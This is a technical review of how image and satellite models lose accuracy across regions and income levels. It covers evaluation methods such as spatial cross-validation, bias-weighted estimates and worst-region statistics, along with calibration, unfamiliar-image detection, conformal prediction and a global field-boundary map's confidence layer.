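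Most of the evidence on household objects comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in homes with recorded incomes. *DINOv2* (2023) uses a version with 16,073 images of 94 kinds of object, from 289 households in 54 countries. Early tests, published in 2019, found that recognition systems did relatively poorly on items from countries with low household incomes.

The gap was smaller but still large in 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for three generations of image encoders, all trained on images without captions.

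| Model | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

The accuracy gap between high- and low-income homes fell from 27 points with SEERv2 to 21 with DINOv3, but the ratio of their error rates rose, from 3.0 times as many errors per image in low-income homes to 3.3 times as many. Such comparisons are reliable only within one study. The DINOv2 paper reports that its model was 25.7% less accurate in Africa than in Europe, while the figures in *DINOv3* imply a difference of 17.5% for the same model, so the two teams must have scored it differently.

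The regional gap may be largely an income gap. According to *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), 55% of Dollar Street's African images come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. If DINOv3's accuracy depended only on income, each region's mix of low-, medium- and high-income images would put it at 77% in Africa and 88% in Europe, close to the actual 76.7% and 90.7%. Income would account for about 11 of the 14 points in the gap.

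This calculation is rough because the image counts come from a larger version of the dataset, and the homes may not fall into quite the same income groups. More seriously, 56% of the low-income images are African, so the low-income score may partly reflect region. Photographs from poor European homes would help separate the effects of income and region.

Models trained on images and text show little sign that the gap is closing by itself. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes an encoder whose developers added multilingual data to make it more culturally diverse. In one matched comparison with the previous version, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the results split by income showed little or no benefit. The model improved more at identifying where a photograph was taken, which evidently doesn't guarantee better recognition of the objects in it. On GeoDE, a collection of object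 photographs from different parts of the world, its accuracy at naming the region after ten examples rose from 36.2% to 44.4%.

*STAMP* (2026) compared many models on 1,600 Dollar Street images and found that better models gained more accuracy on images from higher-income homes than on those from lower-income homes. The opposite happened from DINOv2 to DINOv3, where accuracy rose 2.2 points for low-income homes and 0.4 for high-income homes. The DINO models had little room left to improve on high-income images, which may explain the difference.

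These tests cover encoders, not full chat assistants. Developers often use encoders such as SigLIP 2 to process images for an assistant, so a weakness in the encoder can carry over to the assistant. But an assistant can use the rest of the scene to work out what an unfamiliar object is for, and its gap could be larger or smaller than the encoder's.

The names of objects may be part of the problem. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that the scores for Dollar Street's object names generally rise with income. A photograph of three stones around a fire, for example, may match "stove" poorly even though it shows what a family cooks on. Adding a description of the object's function to its name almost eliminated the relationship between income and score, and scores rose most for poorer homes. The images and the model were the same,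 so the original gap can't be due only to blurry photographs or bad lighting.

This result should be easy to use, because rewriting a list of names costs far less than photographing thousands of homes. But it is weaker evidence about recognition, because a higher matching score for the right description doesn't guarantee a correct answer if the scores for wrong descriptions rise too. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analysed captions about 20 common subjects, such as houses and roads, in three large training sets and found that some parts of the world appear far more often than others. This imbalance points to a cause that new wording wouldn't remove.

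### Medical images

Medical tests usually come with two accuracy figures. *Sensitivity*, the medical name for recall, is the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Both can change when a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, and the remedy depends on whether the equipment, the patients or only the frequency of the disease differs.

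Differences in equipment and laboratory methods can make the same disease look different in images, a problem called covariate shift. In Camelyon17, part of the WILDS benchmark, a model decides whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour. The images come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, a small, wealthy country with good medical care. Even so, accuracy fell from 93.2% on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data to 70.3% on images from a hospital that didn't.

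The size of that drop is uncertain because accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, and its slides may have been harder to classify. Group-robust training didn't help, with an accuracy of 68.4%. A method that trains the model to produce similar features for every hospital did even worse, at 59.5%.

RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, contains 125,510 microscope images of laboratory cells from 51 experimental batches. The model has to identify which genetic change scientists made to the cells. On the same test images, accuracy was 39.8% when the training data included images from the test batches and 29.9% when it didn't. Because the cells don't come from different groups of patients, disease rates and ethnicity can't explain this ten-point gap. Differences between batches are enough to reduce accuracy substantially, even when the images serve the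 same scientific purpose.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how a model's errors divide between missed tumours and false alarms, which is what matters most to a clinic. If half of the test images contain tumours, an accuracy of 70% could mean that sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, so the model misses three tumours in ten. It could also mean a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 42%, so the model catches nearly every tumour but raises a false alarm for more than half of the healthy samples. A hospital could sometimes correct the second model by raising the score at which it reports a tumour, but that wouldn't be enough if the model could no longer distinguish tumours from healthy tissue.

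A change in prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, is label shift. If nothing else changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but precision falls as the disease becomes rarer. Precision also falls in cropland maps when cropland is scarce.

Patients may also differ between countries. For example, a model might find 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. In a country with regular screening, where half of the tumours are small, its sensitivity would be 77.5%. In a country where people usually see a doctor late and only a tenth are small, it would be 91.5%. The model would appear to work better in the country with worse access to care, although it is equally likely to find a tumour of a given size in both. Comparing sensitivity for each tumour size would correct for this difference.

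Koh and colleagues urge similar caution about differences between demographic groups. Several earlier studies found only small differences in medical models' accuracy across groups, although the groups' health differed considerably. One study of sensitivity found larger differences, but these may reflect how common the diseases were in each group's data. A model can also lose accuracy when hospitals change how they define or record a diagnosis (concept shift), even if its patients and scanners stay the same.

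Researchers can best isolate the effect of the equipment by scanning the same tissue slides on both hospitals' machines, which keeps the patients and diagnoses identical. To isolate the effect of the patients, they can use one machine and one preparation method for samples from both places. A study that reports only one accuracy figure for each country doesn't separate these effects, so a hospital reading it wouldn't know whether to recalibrate its scanner, adjust the model's threshold or collect new training data.

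## How to test a model for regions it has not seen

The accuracy a model seems to lose in a new country depends partly on how researchers choose the test data. Adjei's African maize models had positive R² values when the test fields came from the same five countries as the training fields, and negative values when the test fields came from a country not in the training data. Developers often publish only scores from random splits, which are standard practice in machine learning.

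### Why random splits give high scores

Places near each other tend to be alike, a pattern that statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose surveyors label 200 fields of 25 Sentinel-2 pixels each, and a developer assigns 80% of the pixels at random to training and the rest to testing. An average test pixel then has about 19 pixels from its own field in the training data, all with the same crop, sown by the same farmer on the same day. A model could memorise each field's reflectance and crop, score almost perfectly, and fail in the next village. Assigning whole fields to training or testing removes these near-copies, but a neighbouring field may still be in the training data, often with the same crop and soil.

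The choice of test can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) reports that R² for a map of forest biomass in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the model was tested. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a similar contrast for a global map of soil nematodes, with an R² of 0.46 from random splits and 0.19 from splits that kept nearby samples together.

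### What each kind of test measures

In cross-validation, a developer divides the labelled data into parts called folds, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the fold left out, repeating until every fold has been tested on. The result depends on which data go into each fold.

| Test | What the developer holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | Labelled examples chosen at random | Accuracy on more data like the labelled data |
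| Spatial blocks | All labels within a square, such as 5 km across | Accuracy some distance from the nearest label |
| Leave-one-region-out | All labels from one region or country | Accuracy in a similar region that has no labels |
| Probability sample | New labels from random points across the target area | Accuracy of a finished map over that area |

A leave-one-region-out test most closely matches using a model in an unlabelled country, but its sample size is the number of countries. Suppose a model scores 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% and 45% in five held-out countries, an average of 66%. If the countries were a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% range for a sixth country would start at about 24% and have no useful upper limit. Labelling ten thousand more fields in the same five countries would hardly narrow this range.

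Developers also have to keep the held-out region out of every earlier decision. If they use its labels to choose a probability threshold or pick the best of several models, the test no longer represents a region without labels. Scoring a second model trained with local labels provides a control that separates the effect of leaving the region out from the difficulty of the region itself, as in the Rajasthan tree benchmark. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) provides both random and geographic test sets for five environmental tasks. Pretraining tended to help when labels were few, but models still generalised poorly to new places.

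*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) defines a probability sample as one in which every location in the target area has a positive and known chance of selection. The chances needn't be equal, because analysts can correct for them. Suppose a tenth of the land lies near roads, and an agency checks 200 random points there and 200 elsewhere. If the map is right at 90% of the roadside points and 70% of the others, the raw average is 80%, but weighting by land area gives 72%. The method is expensive because someone has to label the remote points too. A national sample may also contain very few points from any one district, so an agency that wants results for each district has to set a minimum number of points for each.

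### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Some statisticians think that spatial blocks replace one bias with another. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) treated an existing biomass map of a large part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any model trained on it. They drew 500 training cells, repeated this 500 times, and compared several ways of estimating that error.

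Spatial cross-validation overstated the error whether the training cells covered the area evenly, at random or in clusters. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when coverage was even or random, but understated the error when the cells were clustered. Estimates from an independent random sample of the map were right on average in every case.

The spatial tests were so pessimistic because they kept training and test points about 350 km apart. That removed whole types of environment from training, although the real map would have had training points near most locations. Wadoux and colleagues also reject the idea that test points must be far from training points. Some test points chosen at random from the whole map will fall beside training points, just as some of the map does.

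Meyer and Pebesma (2022) reply in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that few map makers have a probability sample. None of the global studies they discuss had one, and most relied on merged databases with samples concentrated in Europe and North America. They argue that a test should reproduce the distances between the labels and the places on the map. If all the labels come from one cluster, no split can reproduce those distances, and nobody can assess the map's accuracy far from the cluster. They want map makers to grey out the areas where accuracy can't be assessed.

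The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Both prefer a probability sample, and both accept that random folds make a model look better than it is when its labels are clustered. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found that spatial splits clearly help in judging models, but it doesn't extend that finding to map accuracy.

Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with two more arrangements of training points, one that left parts of the area uncovered and one with all the points in a separate region. They also tried a compromise called nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM), which forms folds so that test points are about as far from training points as the mapped locations are from the labels. Its error estimates were reliable except when the training points came from a separate region, where both kNNDM and spatial blocks understated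 the error. Testing on spatial blocks, which Wadoux and colleagues call too pessimistic, may therefore still understate the error for a country without labels.

### Labels from convenient places

A better split can't correct for fields that surveyors never visit. Survey teams drive along roads, skip small plots and avoid steep ground. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, using five regions of France, Germany and Slovenia where farm registries list the crop on every declared parcel. They drew 1,000 labels at a time, imitating six documented survey habits, and trained models to separate each region's most common crop from all others. The registries let them compare each test score with the true macro-F1.

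The table gives the average error of each estimate under the survey habit that was most misleading in that region. Positive numbers mean the test overstated the model's performance.

| Region | Survey habit | Random folds | 5 km blocks | kNNDM | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška, Slovenia | Favouring large parcels | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Vaucluse, France | Using one pilot area | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
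| Hérault, France | Favouring large parcels | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, France | Using one pilot area | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Osnabrück, Germany | Favouring large parcels | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Blocks hardly helped in the three regions with the largest errors, because the test labels still came from large parcels or the pilot area. Favouring fields near roads made almost no difference in any region, so an unrepresentative sample does not always give misleading results. The researchers chose regions where they expected large errors, so these numbers are probably near the upper end for such survey habits in Europe. Errors might be larger in smallholder regions, since the tests involved larger parcels and only one survey habit at a time.

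For the weighted estimate, Zaytar and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the labelled parcels from a random sample of all parcels. If q is the probability it assigns to a parcel being in the labelled group, then

weight = (1 − q) / q

A roadside parcel of a very common type might have q = 0.9 and a weight of 0.11, while a parcel of a type that surveyors rarely reached might have q = 0.2 and a weight of 4. Adding the crop model's predictions on unlabelled parcels improved the results only slightly over using the weights alone. The method assumes that parcels with similar embeddings have similar errors whether or not a surveyor visited them. Like other weighting methods for covariate shift, it fails under concept shift and for types of land without labels.

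A Kenyan dataset shows how large and how uncertain the correction can be. Surveyors with helmet-mounted cameras photographed fields from the road, and each photograph supplied two labels, "crop" for the field and "non-crop" for the camera's position on the road. A crop/non-crop classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with 5 km blocks and 0.61 after weighting. Trees cover 44% of the region but are scarce in the labels, so the model had probably learned to tell fields from roads better than from woodland.

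The 95% interval for the weighted score was 0.34 to 0.82. It is so wide because a few labels carried most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*,

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals the number of labels if all the weights are the same. Here it was 20, out of 2,478 labels. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size, since the score fell in all 30 repeat runs. Weighting made no consistent difference to the scores for two other Kenyan datasets.

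Uneven sampling can also make a test overstate a model's error. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany and found that standard cross-validation could do this because of where the monitoring stations were. Their method weights the test points so that they match the whole map in environmental conditions and distance from the nearest training point.

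### Why the lowest regional score is too low

Worst-region accuracy can reveal a failure that the average hides, but the lowest of many scores partly reflects chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 regions, and a developer tests it on 100 images from each. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 72% by chance alone.

If p is the true accuracy and n is the number of images per region, the expected lowest score is approximately

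p − c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one region's score. The factor c grows with the number of regions, from about 1.2 for 5 regions to about 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100, so dividing the same map into more regions makes the worst one look worse. The next table keeps p at 80% and the number of regions at 20.

| Images per region | Expected lowest score | 95% margin for one region alone | 95% margin for all 20 together |
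|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.3% | ±7.8 points | ±12.1 points |
| 400 | 76.2% | ±3.9 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 77.6% | ±2.5 points | ±3.8 points |
| 2,500 | 78.5% | ±1.6 points | ±2.4 points |

The last column is the right one for a developer who picks out the worst region after looking at all of them. If the worst of 20 regions has 72 correct answers out of 100, its ordinary 95% interval is 62.5% to 79.9%, which excludes 80%, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent intervals misses its true value is 64%. Using a 99.75% interval for each region lowers that chance to about 5%. The worst region's interval then runs from 57% to 83%, which includes 80%. A margin of 5 points for all 20 regions together requires about 590 images per region, compared with about 250 for a single region chosen in advance.

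These figures assume independent images, but survey teams usually collect many from the same village. If 100 images come from ten villages and the correlation between errors within a village is 0.2, the images provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The expected lowest score in the example then drops to between 67% and 68%. Spreading the same number of images over more villages would help more than adding images from the same villages.

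A developer who can't afford more labels can use half of the images to find the worst region and the other half to measure its accuracy, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't lower the measured score. The developer can also estimate how much the regions really differ. With 100 images each and a true accuracy near 80%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4 points between regional scores. If the observed standard deviation is 6 points, the standard deviation of the regions' true accuracies is about √(6² − 4²), or 4.5 points.

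Average performance is still not a safer guide than performance on the weakest subgroups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) compared models with satisfactory accuracy on older FMoW images and found that their performance on the weakest subgroups helped identify which would do best on later images.

### EarthShift

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) presents a public benchmark for measuring how much accuracy models lose when conditions change. The benchmark pairs datasets to score each model both on data like its training data and on data from a different place, period, scale or sensor. Doerksen and Kerner tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks covering five types of shift.

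The models did about 20% worse on the unfamiliar data, whatever their design, size, pretraining or method of fine-tuning. Models pretrained on ordinary images, and even models trained only on labelled examples, were about as robust as the others. No model was best against every type of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three ranked first for one or two types. A ministry that wants to use a model in a new country should therefore compare results for geographic shift, because the model with the best overall average may not be the best there.

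The 20% figure is an average over several kinds of change, so it doesn't estimate the effect of moving a model to a new country. In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) also object that benchmarks like EarthShift usually change several things at once, which makes failures hard to explain. For example, images from another country may also come from a different sensor or season. *RSPDBench* keeps the scene and its label fixed and changes only the image, such as by blurring or brightening it. The models most robust to blurring tended to be the least robust to changes in brightness. A model could therefore lose accuracy in a new country just because the images there come from a different satellite.

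### Predicting the loss without labels

Every test so far needs labels from the target region or from regions like it. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the loss from the images or even the coordinates alone. For each pair of countries, A and B, they trained one model in each and tested both in B:

transfer loss = (accuracy in B of the model from B − accuracy in B of the model from A) / accuracy in B of the model from B

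Because both models face the same test images, a country that is simply harder to classify doesn't count as a transfer failure.

They then measured the distance between the two countries' data with *optimal transport*, which matches one collection of points to another with the least total movement. Suppose three images from A have greenness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three from B have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. This matching moves the values by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, an average of about 0.07. The researchers did the same with image embeddings, which have many more numbers per image, and with coordinate embeddings from the location encoder GeoCLIP.

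The table gives the rank correlation between distance and transfer loss. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the country pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by transfer loss.

| What the distance compares | Flickr photographs | FMoW satellite images | GeoDE object photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Image embeddings | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
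| GeoCLIP location embeddings | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Image and GeoCLIP embeddings together | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

For satellite images, GeoCLIP predicted transfer better than the images themselves did, so someone can roughly estimate transfer before downloading any data. *Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts* (Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that distances between image or location embeddings can stand in for a test of transfer when there are no labels.

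The estimate is good enough for deciding which countries to test first, but not for approving a map. Even the best distance explained only 41% of the variation in transfer loss on the satellite images. That experiment also covered only 25 countries, all with plenty of data, while the countries that most need a prediction have little. The 25 countries form 600 ordered pairs, but many pairs share a country, so they amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests. The results may not hold for crops, because the experiments covered only image and text classification and none involved crop types or yields. The distances also ignore labels, so they cannot detect concept shift.

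### A minimum regional test report

*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers on these models report too little for readers to choose between them. A buyer who wants to know whether a crop map will work in a particular country needs at least a table like this one, which shows invented results for a maize map.

| Country | Local labels in training | Field size | Season | Maize fields tested | Recall | 95% interval |
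|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Over 2 ha | Main | 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| B | No | Under 0.5 ha | Main | 150 | 60% | 52% to 67% |
| B | No | Under 0.5 ha | Second | 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |

Recall has to be reported with the number of true maize fields, because other fields don't affect it. Precision has to be reported with the number of fields the model labelled as maize, and with its own interval. If the product is a map of field outlines, the model should be scored on whole fields, since pixel scores can hide fields that the model has merged.

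The developer should also state how surveyors chose the fields, which land they could not reach, and how many villages the fields came from. If the scores are weighted, the developer should give the effective sample size beside them. For country B, the report should include the score of a model trained with local labels, if there are enough to train one, so that a buyer can tell whether more labels would help. The last row is worth printing even though its interval is too wide to be very useful, because a buyer who saw only the main-season result might assume the map also works in the second season.

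## Detecting unreliable predictions

Outside the regions covered by a test report, map users have predictions but no labels to check them against. Developers have therefore looked for warning signs they can compute from the image and the model alone, ideally numbers that rise when a prediction is likely to be wrong.

### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The simplest such number is *softmax confidence*. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

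probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

The softmax function turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 for wheat, maize and rice into probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%, and the confidence is the largest of these, 94%. It assigns no probability to "none of these", so if the field grows teff, an Ethiopian cereal missing from the list, the three listed crops still share all the probability, and one of them may get 94%.

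Some methods measure how much the answer depends on accidents of training. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training. If a developer leaves it on and runs the same image 30 times, the result is 30 slightly different sets of probabilities. The usual summary is the entropy of their average:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. If every run gives wheat and maize 50% each, the entropy of the runs' average prediction is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if half the runs give wheat 100% and the other half give maize 100%, although the runs disagree only in the second case. Subtracting the average entropy of the single runs (0.69 in the first case, 0 in the second) isolates the disagreement. An *ensemble* uses several separately trained models instead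 of several runs of one model. This takes more computation, but the models can differ in more ways.

Distance in feature space is measured from an image's embedding to the embeddings of the training images, or to the average embedding of the nearest class, regardless of the predicted label. A large distance means that the image is unfamiliar, but the prediction may still be correct. A glacier, for example, may be far from every training image and still be easy to classify as "not a field". But cocoa under shade trees may lie close to thousands of training images of forest and get the wrong label.

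### Calibration under cloud, noise and blur

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If 60 predictions have a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other 40 have a confidence and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.06.

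In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four satellite and aerial datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings, then degraded the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Confidence fell much less, so nearly every model became overconfident.

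| Encoders pretrained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, middle level of cloud | The same cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling, a common correction shown in the last column, divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out images. Dividing the scores in the wheat example by 2 lowers the confidence from 94% to 74%. Temperature scaling made almost no difference under cloud because the researchers chose the number on clean images, as a developer who doesn't yet know what the model will encounter would have to. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at the middle level, but for Prithvi they increased the error at the highest. All five shared one encoder, so an ensemble of separately trained encoders might do better. A Gaussian-process classifier,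 which outputs a spread of plausible answers, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Encoders pretrained on satellite images had a larger calibration error than the other group at every level and type of image damage. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' embeddings changed less as the images got worse, which may be why confidence stayed high. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the two groups of encoders also differ in size and design.

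Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions for a human to check raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but the gain disappeared as the damage got worse, because many of the errors had high confidence. The ranking of encoders by calibration error (ECE) on clean images was also nearly unrelated to their ranking at the middle level of cloud, with a correlation of 0.07.

The study used damaged images of familiar kinds of places and didn't move any model to a new region. Prithvi's confidence also stayed high when its images came from the wrong season, so the problem isn't limited to cloud and noise. Buyers currently have little evidence for judging whether a model's confidence is reliable, since none of the 152 papers on geospatial foundation models that Lehmann and colleagues checked reported a calibration measure.

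### TARDIS

Ekim and colleagues built TARDIS, which uses a trained model's activations (the numbers its inner layers produce as they process an image) to detect unfamiliar images. It needs some of the model's training images and some unlabelled images from elsewhere. TARDIS groups the activations of both sets into clusters. If training images make up less than a chosen share of a cluster (10% in the global run), it marks the other images there as unfamiliar. It then trains a small classifier on these marks to estimate the probability that a new image is unfamiliar. TARDIS doesn't change the original model.

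Researchers usually measure a detector by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a model trained on western Europe, TARDIS detected images from eastern Europe with an AUC of 0.89, close to the 0.91 of a version trained on the true origins. When the researchers left a class out of training to test whether TARDIS could detect it, the AUC ranged from 1.00 for seas and lakes to 0.56 for highways.

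TARDIS ranks first in the paper's comparison with five other detectors, with an average AUC of 0.98 for changes in place, time or type of disaster and 0.95 for missing classes. But the paper's individual results for TARDIS average 0.95 and 0.88. By those averages, TARDIS ties with the best alternative in the first group and ranks below four of the five in the second, including plain softmax confidence at 0.90.

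Ekim and colleagues also ran TARDIS on 1,200 random patches of land around the world, using a field-outlining model trained on Fields of The World. TARDIS most often flagged polar ice and deserts, such as the Sahara and inner Australia. These places look unlike farmland, but a warning there is of little use if the model correctly finds no fields. The researchers didn't measure whether flagged patches had more errors. Like other methods that rely on unlabelled images, TARDIS also can't detect concept shift.

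### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal method returns a set of labels, such as "maize or sorghum", and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. The developer sets aside n labelled examples for calibration and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label. For a guarantee of 1 − α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The set for a new image includes every label whose score, calculated the same way, is at most q.

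With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, although a poor model needs larger prediction sets. It requires the calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With 99 calibration examples, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

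A new region breaks this assumption. If the model tends to give the correct crop a lower probability there, more than 10% of the scores will exceed q. The sets may also stay small, leaving the user with no warning. A model that gives Argentine maize a 97% probability of being winter wheat will return a set containing only winter wheat. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee also failed when only the class proportions changed. It suggests recalibrating with representative data from each new setting, which for a crop map means collecting local labels.

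Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't extend to subgroups, so coverage can be far below the target in a region that supplies few of the images.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that prediction sets calibrated on data-rich regions of FMoW, such as the Americas, fell far short of their 90% coverage target in other regions. On PovertyMap, calibrating on only urban or only rural places gave coverage as low as about 60%. To fix this, they build a prediction set for each region and combine them all, using scores designed to keep the combined set small. This restores the coverage guarantee for images from any of those regions, or any mixture of them, but not for images from regions without calibration data.

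Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, instead choose one region for each image. Their method shifts the image's embedding slightly at random and finds the region whose training images are most concentrated around it. It then uses that region's classifier and calibration images, giving more weight to the calibration images most like the new one. On FMoW, the prediction sets contained the right label 88.6% of the time, just under the 90% target, and their median size was 7.1 labels out of 62.

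Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe. The prediction sets were larger in Asia and Europe, so they responded to difficulty, but not quite enough. Africa was not among the harder regions, which fits Koh and colleagues' finding that accuracy there was high on images from the same period as the training data. All five regions supplied training and calibration images, so the experiment doesn't show how the sets would behave in a region without labels. The theory also assumes no concept shift and at least one other region with images like those from the new region.

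A set of seven possible land uses can help a human analyst narrow the options, but it is much less useful to a programme that must approve or reject claims automatically.

### The confidence layer of the global field map

In May 2026, Robinson, Muhawenayo and colleagues published the first global map of field boundaries, with a layer estimating where it could be trusted. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution* describes how they ran the PRUE model on Sentinel-2 images of nearly all the world's land. The model produced 3.17 billion polygons in 241 countries and territories, 1.62 billion for 2024 and 1.55 billion for 2025. The training fields came from 24 countries, 17 of them in Europe. None were in North America, China or Australia.

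Many of the polygons do not outline real fields. The 2025 polygons cover about 2.5 billion hectares, while the world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. In Finland, where a national registry allowed a full check, the pixel-level F1 score was 0.83 in the south and below 0.13 in Lapland, where the model outlined bogs, wet meadows and forest clearings as fields.

The confidence layer scores each cell of land, about 500 metres across, from 0 to 1. Robinson and colleagues summarised PRUE's output in each cell with seven numbers, including the counts of field and boundary pixels and their average entropy. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to distinguish cells with real fields from cells without any.

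Cells that overlap a surveyed field were the positive examples. Negative examples were harder to find, because a cell without a surveyed field may still contain an unsurveyed one. The researchers kept a candidate negative cell only if, on average, no more than two of eight existing cropland maps showed crops there. This rule removed 89% of the candidates.

The AUC was 0.82 in ordinary cross-validation. When the researchers left out one country at a time, it averaged 0.84, ranging from 0.64 in Brazil to 0.95 in Slovakia. But Brazil also had the highest recall, at 97% of surveyed field pixels, so a low AUC doesn't necessarily mean a bad map. Brazil's labels cover only some of its fields, which may have distorted its score.

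These figures are probably too optimistic for a country like Ethiopia. Removing the doubtful negatives made the test easier. Without that step the AUC was only 0.58, though mislabelled cells explain part of the difference. More importantly, the researchers left each country out only when training the confidence layer. PRUE had already been trained on fields from all of those countries, but on none from Ethiopia.

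The default map includes only polygons in cells that score at least 0.4, which leaves 844 million of the 1.55 billion for 2025. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would leave about 350 million.

Users could mistake the score for the chance that a cell contains real fields. The researchers balanced cells with and without real fields in training, but real places don't have that balance. If the score is otherwise accurate, 0.4 means about a 73% chance where 80% of the cells with predictions contain real fields, and about a 7% chance where only 10% do. A version of the polygons from Fields of the World adds to the confusion by rescaling the scores so that 0.578 becomes 100. Its recommended cutoff of 69 equals 0.4 on the original scale.

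### What the filter removed in Ethiopia

Robinson and colleagues compared the default filter's effect in three places. It kept all the polygons in Beauce, a French region of large grain fields, and about 30% in Extremadura, Spain. In the Arsi highlands of Ethiopia it removed all of them, although the unfiltered polygons visually matched real smallholder fields. Nobody has measured the accuracy of those polygons against local labels.

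Small field size may itself lower the score, because small fields have more boundary per hectare of interior and the ratio of field to boundary pixels is one of the seven inputs. Worldwide, though, the filter kept nearly the same share of polygons (54%) as of mapped area (55%), so it doesn't simply remove small polygons everywhere.

In Zambia, filtering cut 39.4 million polygons to 6.9 million. That is close to the 7.7 million in a separate map made from sharper images, but the filtered polygons cover 1.9 million hectares and those in the other map cover 9.2 million, partly because PRUE breaks single fields into fragments. Neither map is a ground survey, but comparing only the counts would make the filtered map seem nearly complete.

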